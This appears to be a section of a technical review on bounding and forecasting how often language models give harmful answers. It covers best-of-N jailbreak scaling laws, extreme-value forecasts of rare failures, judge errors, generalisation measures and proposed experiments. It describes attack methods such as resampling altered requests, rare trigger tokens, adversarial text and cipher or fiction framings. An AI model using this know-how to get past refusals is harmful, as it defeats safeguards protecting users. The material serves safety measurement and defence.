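In most of the experiments the judge was a list of keywords, so a warning that named one of the listed chemicals would count as harmful. The limits are therefore exact for keyword matches but not for harm. The search does produce examples of failures, which a developer can use for further training. In one experiment it found a rare token after which the model gave harmful responses.

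A lower limit on the harm rate can't show that a model is safe, but a tree can also give an upper limit. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that hold with certainty for a given prompt, and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a tree that keeps the most probable tokens at each step and counts the discarded probability as unknown. The harm rate can't exceed the harmful share plus the unknown share. If the kept tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, at most 10% is unknown after ten tokens, but up to 72% is unknown after 128. The upper limit is therefore most useful for very short responses.

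### From one attempt to ten thousand

A low failure rate can still produce many failures in a heavily used product. If each attempt independently fails with probability 0.0001, the chance of no failures in 10,000 attempts is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% after 30,000 attempts.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 0.1%, the upper limit supported by 3,000 responses without a failure, a million responses could include 1,000 failures. The paper states that this estimate assumes independent queries, but the expected number only requires the average rate to stay the same. The 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts at that rate does require independence,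 as well as the same chance of failure on every attempt.

The chance of getting a harmful answer usually differs between requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends many altered copies of a refused request until one works. Suppose the average success rate is 0.0001 per attempt. If every harmful request has this same chance, 63% of them get a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts. But if one request in 1,000 has a 10% chance and the others have none, the average is the same and only 0.1% of requests succeed, however many attempts are made.

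Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. After N attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution with parameter α, the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so

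share of requests without a success ≈ C·N^(−α),

where C doesn't depend on N. This is a power law. At α = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cut the share only tenfold. If all requests had the same chance, a hundred times as many attempts could cut it from 37% to practically zero.

### Forecasts from 100 attempts

To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues try each request n times, estimate α from the number of successes, and multiply the share of requests without a success by (n/N)^α. They tested this on 159 harmful requests with all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two AI judges. They compared the forecasts with the results of 10,000 real attempts per request.

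One method used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple method that treats the success rates in the first 100 attempts as exact. The simple method gives a request that failed all 100 times a success rate of zero, so it tends to forecast too few successes.

The better method's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. Nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous for a developer than forecasting too high. The Beta distribution failed or barely passed a statistical check in three combinations. Because 72% to 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, the experiment tested forecasts of common failures more than rare ones.

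An attack's success on the first attempt poorly predicted its success after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters was at first less successful than using a model trained to write adversarial text, but it was more successful by the fifteenth attempt.

The power law itself is doubtful over a larger number of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, checked forecasts against up to 10,000 attempts per request on two small Qwen models and found that α rises with the number of attempts. A forecast with a fixed α therefore overestimates how many requests the model will still resist. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adversarial text in the prompt can change the growth from polynomial to exponential, at least in weaker models. Biroli argues that such a change may only reflect a small set of test requests,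 because the hardest request eventually determines the curve.

### The worst prompt in a large deployment

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst of users' many prompts is to produce unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a test with no failures so far. For each test prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal when tested once may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and prompts with higher probabilities are more worrying even if none has produced a failure.

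The forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that if p is the highest probability among n prompts, −log p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 test prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so a developer who saw nothing above 10^−4 in testing would forecast a highest probability of 10^−2 among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 among 100,000.

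Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

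Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without sampling. Many other sentences would be just as harmful. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment contains the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce it, because small probabilities add up. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

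The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. They expect the method to extend to that scale, but it would have to extrapolate over about six orders of magnitude.

### When the forecasts fail

A forecast from test prompts can miss a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a test of Jones and colleagues' method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The risk score was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. The paper suggests training models so that their highest risks become easier to forecast.

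Attackers who learn from refusals break the assumption of a fixed source. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts on a given request are independent and equally likely to succeed, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. In Anthropic's public challenge, the first complete successes came after five days. A bound based on those five days would have covered further attempts of the same kind, but not attempts that used what participants had learned.

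The guarantee also stops applying when the model is updated, because the samples came from the old version. Testing 3,000 new responses is practical, but the chance that at least one limit is wrong grows with the number of releases. To be 95% confident that the limits for 52 weekly releases all hold, a developer has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, as Jawad and colleagues do for candidate prompts. Each release then needs about 6,950 responses with no failures to support a limit of 0.1%.

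Developers can also forecast how an update will behave before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model continues a random sample of conversations that users had with its predecessor. Across 60 comparisons for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates of unwanted behaviour had a correlation of 0.91, though the correlation would be the same if every forecast were too low by the same factor. When the actual rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the method was more accurate than assuming no change in only three of nine cases, compared with eight of eleven for larger changes.

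The judge is often the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose a product fails once in 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in 200. Among 30,000 responses there are about three failures and 150 false alarms. People can recheck the flagged responses, but any harmful responses the judge missed are among the nearly 30,000 it didn't flag. If the judge catches only 30% of harmful responses, 3,000 responses without a flag support an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. The developer has to measure that 30% by testing the judge on responses that people have labelled harmful.

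Biroli's human audit of answers from one of the Qwen models found that two AI judges had flagged harmless answers and passed harmful ones. One judge flagged 4.4% of all answers, but only 14% of those were harmful. The other flagged 0.3%, of which 79% were harmful. Among answers that both judges passed, 3% were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. If the 3% is representative, the judges missed more harmful answers than they caught.

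## Experiments that would connect a guarantee to observed behaviour

Repeated sampling shows how often a product failed in a test, but not why. A theorem about learning might supply a reason, and perhaps a forecast for conditions that nobody has tested. To show that a theorem describes a product, researchers need:

- a measurable counterpart for each of its terms, which for a mistake bound include the candidate rules, the correct labels and the moment at which the system learns each label;
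- a number calculated before the test, so that the result can contradict it (which was impossible for the bound that Spelda and Stritecky predicted);
- behaviour that moves when they change the theoretical quantity and keep everything else the same;
- a forecast that beats the failure rate on held-out examples, which takes no theory to compute.

Held-out rates are hard to improve on as estimates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes them as sharp estimates that depend on every detail of the learned weights and the data. But a held-out rate gives no reason to expect a particular result from a deeper network or a different source of data, so a theory could improve on it in those cases.

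### Ranking thousands of image networks

The method for such tests comes from research on image classifiers. A *generalisation measure* is a number computed from a trained network, and often its training data, that should be larger when the network does much worse on new data than on its training data. Many are the complexity terms of error bounds. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

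Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at about the same loss every time, because otherwise the loss alone would have helped predict which networks generalise well. They checked whether each measure ranked the networks by *generalisation gap*, the test error minus the training error.

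A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and −1 means a reversed one. For each of seven settings, Jiang and colleagues computed the correlation among networks that differed only in that setting, then averaged the results. The method matters because a measure that tracks only depth and is otherwise random scores 0.362 when all networks are ranked together, but 0.11 with this averaging.

| Measure | What it captures | Average score | Score for depth |
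|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | How easily changes to the weights raise the training loss | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| Path norm | The size of the weights along all paths through the network | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| VC dimension | The flexibility of the whole class of networks | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Spectral bound | How far each layer can stretch its input | −0.434 | −0.908 |

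Deeper networks have a higher VC dimension, but here they generalised better. A developer who chose between two depths by taking the network with the lower VC dimension would nearly always have picked the worse one.

The sharpness measure ordered about three pairs in four correctly. Jiang and colleagues also scored a rule of thumb for each of the seven settings, for example that larger learning rates generalise better. These rules require no calculation, and their average score of 0.588 was slightly better than the sharpness measure's.

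A setting can also change both the measure and the gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested how much information a measure adds about the gap when one or two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sharpness measure scored 0.054, compared with 0.050 for the true gap after adding random noise of 5 percentage points.

### Failures behind a good average

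Dziugaite and colleagues examined each measure's worst case instead of its average. They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, discarding pairs whose generalization gaps differed by no more than noise. For every measure, at least one change of setting made it wrong every time about whether the gap would grow or shrink. Most measures did well when only the amount of training data changed. Width affected the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were usable. Similarly, a study of refusals that averaged over 23 languages could hide a complete failure in one of them.

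A measure can track good generalisation without causing it. For example, one bound for linear classifiers grows with the size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger but leaves every predicted label the same.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found something similar in a deep network. When they switched to another standard training algorithm, the path norm for small training sets fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. They also examined compression bounds, which include the certificates for safety classifiers. The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and the bound was tight mainly because it closely followed the compressed network's training errors.

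A theorem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this record. It covers formulas that estimate a rule's true error from only the training data, the learned rule and the class. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such formula is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data source. The theorem does not cover estimates that use held-out examples, because those are extra data. A measure for refusals therefore needs an assumption about which requests users send or how the developer trains the model.

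### Two measures and a change of conditions

The newest results are more encouraging. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the sharpness and complexity of each network. They predict that one network generalises better than another only when it is lower on both. With one choice of the two measures, these predictions were wrong for 1.5% to 3.4% of pairs in four groups of CIFAR-10 networks. The error rate was 31.3% for wide networks without a standard normalisation step on a harder dataset.

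These error rates leave out every pair on which the two numbers disagree. The researchers also tried 16 combinations of measures on the same networks, so the success of the best one is not a prediction made in advance. The error rate also depended heavily on how they measured sharpness. In one group, it was 49.5% with infinitesimal changes to the weights and 3.4% with large ones. A term in a theorem may correspond to several measurable quantities, and researchers have to choose one before the test.

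Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, compared generalization measures with held-out accuracy as ways to choose among networks trained on clean photographs and tested on degraded ones. In each of 26 groups of networks, they used each method to pick the network with the smallest expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on degraded photographs. They scored each pick from 0 (the best in its group) to 1 (the worst). The average score was 0.132 for the best measure, a form of sharpness, 0.178 for held-out accuracy on clean photographs, and 0.394 for a random pick. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap widely (0.084–0.188 and 0.111–0.255), so the measure's lead may be due to chance. Measures that ranked networks well on clean photographs did not reliably do so on degraded ones.

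Language models that do well on familiar data usually do well on unfamiliar data too, so their results on different tests correlate. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of those results that performance on familiar data predicts, then examines the correlation in what remains. The same method would show whether a theoretical quantity predicts refusal failures among models with equal held-out failure rates.

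The remaining designs are proposals.

### Proposal: train models on rules of known complexity

Researchers could fine-tune open models on two families of artificial refusal rules. The first consists of the thresholds on 1,023 severity levels from the earlier example. In the second, each request belongs to one of ten topics, and a rule separately forbids or permits each topic. Both families contain 1,024 rules and have Littlestone dimension 10, but the VC dimension is 1 for the thresholds and 10 for the topic rules.

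In each run, the researchers pick a rule at random and send requests one at a time. After each response they reveal the correct label and retrain the model on all labels so far. In random order, every severity level is equally likely, while one topic makes up 91% of requests and the other nine make up 1% each. (If all ten were equally common, the model would probably meet them all within about 50 requests, and the higher VC dimension would hardly matter.)

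In adversarial order, the researchers leave the rule open at first and contradict every response, as the adversary did in the earlier threshold example. In the topic family, they ask about a new topic each time. Once only one rule fits their corrections, they search for and send requests that the model still gets wrong.

The table shows the fewest mistakes any learner could make on average when the order is random, and the fewest any deterministic learner could make in the worst case when the order is adversarial. It includes a larger version of each family, in which 19 of the 20 topics each make up 1% of requests.

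| Family | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes on 1,000 random requests | Mistakes in adversarial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 levels | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,048,575 levels | 1 | 20 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 10 topics | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 topics | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

For thresholds, the best learner's chance of a mistake after n random requests is about 1/(2(n + 2)), which gives an expected 3.2 mistakes over 1,000 requests. For topics, the learner has to guess the first time each topic appears, and half of those guesses are wrong.

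If VC dimension describes how the model learns from random requests, extra severity levels should not change the number of mistakes, while extra topics should roughly double it. When requests come in adversarial order, only the mistakes after the first 10 or 20 count as evidence, because the procedure forces those first ones on every learner. Totals of 14 mistakes for ten topics and 15 for 1,023 severity levels would support the Littlestone dimension as a description of the model, whereas totals of 14 and 300 would count against it.

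A further control replaces each severity level with a random code number, such as 412 for level 7. Both dimensions stay the same, because renaming the levels doesn't change the possible labellings. If the number of mistakes rises sharply, the model's handling of numbers matters more than either dimension. A sharp rise is likely, because the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained failed on parities, even though parities have small mistake bounds.

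Models with the same training error may also have learned different rules. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models can behave differently on new inputs. Each run should therefore end with a test that uses new wordings and covers every topic and a wide range of levels.

A Bayesian theory makes a rival prediction, in which a simple rule that is slightly wrong can be favoured over the exact rule until there is enough data. Suppose that ignoring a rare forbidden topic raises the average loss by 0.01, and that the exact rule's complexity is 10 units higher. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory favours the exact rule only when 0.01·n exceeds 10·ln n, where n is the number of examples, so the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Researchers could estimate the differences in loss and complexity in advance and compare the predicted switch with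 the observed one, although gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow the Bayesian theory.

The design also allows a direct comparison between the theory's forecast and one based on the held-out failure rate. After 100 random requests, the best learner errs on 0.5% of new threshold requests and 1.6% of new topic requests. Multiplying these rates by the next 900 requests gives about 4 and 15 mistakes. The theory predicts only 1.1 and 1.6 mistakes, because the learner keeps improving. If a real model's mistake counts are closer to the held-out forecast, the theory has failed where it should predict better.

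Researchers need about 60 runs per family in each order to distinguish an average of 3.2 mistakes from 5 with 90% probability, assuming a standard deviation of up to 3 mistakes between runs. With two orders and four families, that makes 480 short fine-tuning runs for each model, plus the control. The main confounder is what the model already knows. Invented topics would keep its existing refusals from affecting the results, and practice on other rules from the same family would give it something closer to the list of rules that the theorems assume. The test needs no private data, so a university group could run it.

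### Proposal: follow certificates through changes

The certificates by Lamb and colleagues use measurable quantities and give a bound on error in advance. To check how often the bound holds, researchers could draw 200 separate samples of 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, train and certify an 80-bit adaptor on each, and measure its true error on the remaining 100,000 examples. Each certificate may fail with probability up to 5%, so the guarantee allows about ten failures on average. At that rate, sixteen or more failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Since the theorem is proven, that many failures would be evidence that one of its assumptions doesn't hold. For example, the frozen classifier may have seen the data, or many examples may share a prompt.

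The experiment would probably find no failures, which would show little. An adaptor that errs on 17% of 1,000 training examples is guaranteed a true error of at most about 34%, so its true error would have to be more than about twice its training error to break the guarantee.

A more interesting experiment would test whether description length is related to error. Lamb and colleagues report that sorting the types of adaptor by length also sorted them by certificate in 39 of 40 cases, but this was to be expected because length is part of the certificate's formula. Researchers could instead train adaptors of 80 and 576 bits to the same training error. If that error were 17% on 1,000 examples, the certificate would be 34% for the shorter adaptor and about 61% for the longer one. If the longer adaptors did no worse on new data, the certificates would still be valid, but length would not explain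 these classifiers' errors.

The second part of the test changes the language, the system prompt or the generator, one at a time. The guarantee doesn't cover these changes, so a failure would show how quickly a certificate loses its value as a product changes, but wouldn't refute the theorem. Three versions of each change, plus the original conditions, make ten conditions. With 2,000 labelled responses in each, an error rate of 17% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The same 20,000 labels could be used to test any number of classifiers.

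A classifier's error rate can fall when the share of harmful responses changes, even if the classifier is no better at recognising harmful or harmless ones. Suppose it misses 30% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its error rate is 17.5% if half of the responses are harmful, but 7.5% if a new generator makes only a tenth of them harmful. The certificate would appear to hold better after the change, so researchers have to record missed harm and false alarms separately. For responses in other languages, native speakers should check the labels, since a translation can make a harmful response harmless.

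The experiment compares the certificate with two simple forecasts, the classifier's held-out error under the original conditions and its error on 100 newly labelled responses under the changed conditions. If the certificate doesn't improve on either, a developer would do better to put the effort into labelling more responses. Outsiders can run all of this with public datasets and classifiers, but only developers have the traffic that would show how much conditions change in a real product.

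### Proposal: count new kinds of failure in repair records

If a finite mistake bound applies to a product with a fixed refusal policy, new kinds of failure must eventually stop appearing. To see whether they are becoming rarer, a researcher could sort the confirmed failures in developers' repair records into kinds, such as ciphers or requests set in fiction, and count how many kinds first appear in each quarter. Counting kinds instead of failed requests leaves out repeats that occur while developers are working on a repair.

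No record can refute a finite bound unless someone states its value beforehand, and nobody can calculate that value for a real product. The researcher could instead fit a curve that levels off to the first half of the record, and publish a forecast for the second half before counting. The simple forecast to beat is that new kinds keep appearing at the same rate. (Turing's estimate from kinds seen once would be misleading here, because a repaired kind stops recurring and so looks rare.)

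Ming and colleagues made a start by reporting 15 new kinds of threat at Sangfor over three months, but that is too few to show whether the rate is falling. Even if ten had appeared in the first half and five in the second, a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven 30% of the time. With 40 in the first half and 20 in the second, the probability is about 1.4%, so a useful record needs around 60 kinds.

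Several other changes could make the count rise or fall:

| What changes | Effect on the count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal policy | Newly forbidden content looks like a new kind of failure | Count only failures under rules that stayed the same |
| Attackers' effort | Fewer attempts look like fewer weaknesses | Have a team of fixed size attack the product for the same number of hours each quarter |
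| Detection | Failures that nobody notices are missing | Plant known failures and measure how many the monitoring finds |
| The definition of a kind | Broad kinds run out sooner | Let two people who don't know the dates sort the failures independently |
| The model | A replacement may bring new weaknesses | Keep a separate count for each model |

If new kinds of attack keep appearing at a steady rate while the attacking team's effort and the policy stay the same, a finite bound could still exist, but it would be too large to help the developer plan. A count that levels off only weakly supports the theory, because the attacking team may have run out of ideas. Repeated failures provide a more specific test, because if a product learns like the halving learner, a kind of attack should not succeed again after the developer has fully fixed it.

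Developers and the companies that run their bounty programmes hold most of these records. They could publish the date and kind of each failure, the hours spent on attacks and the dates of policy changes without releasing any working jailbreak.
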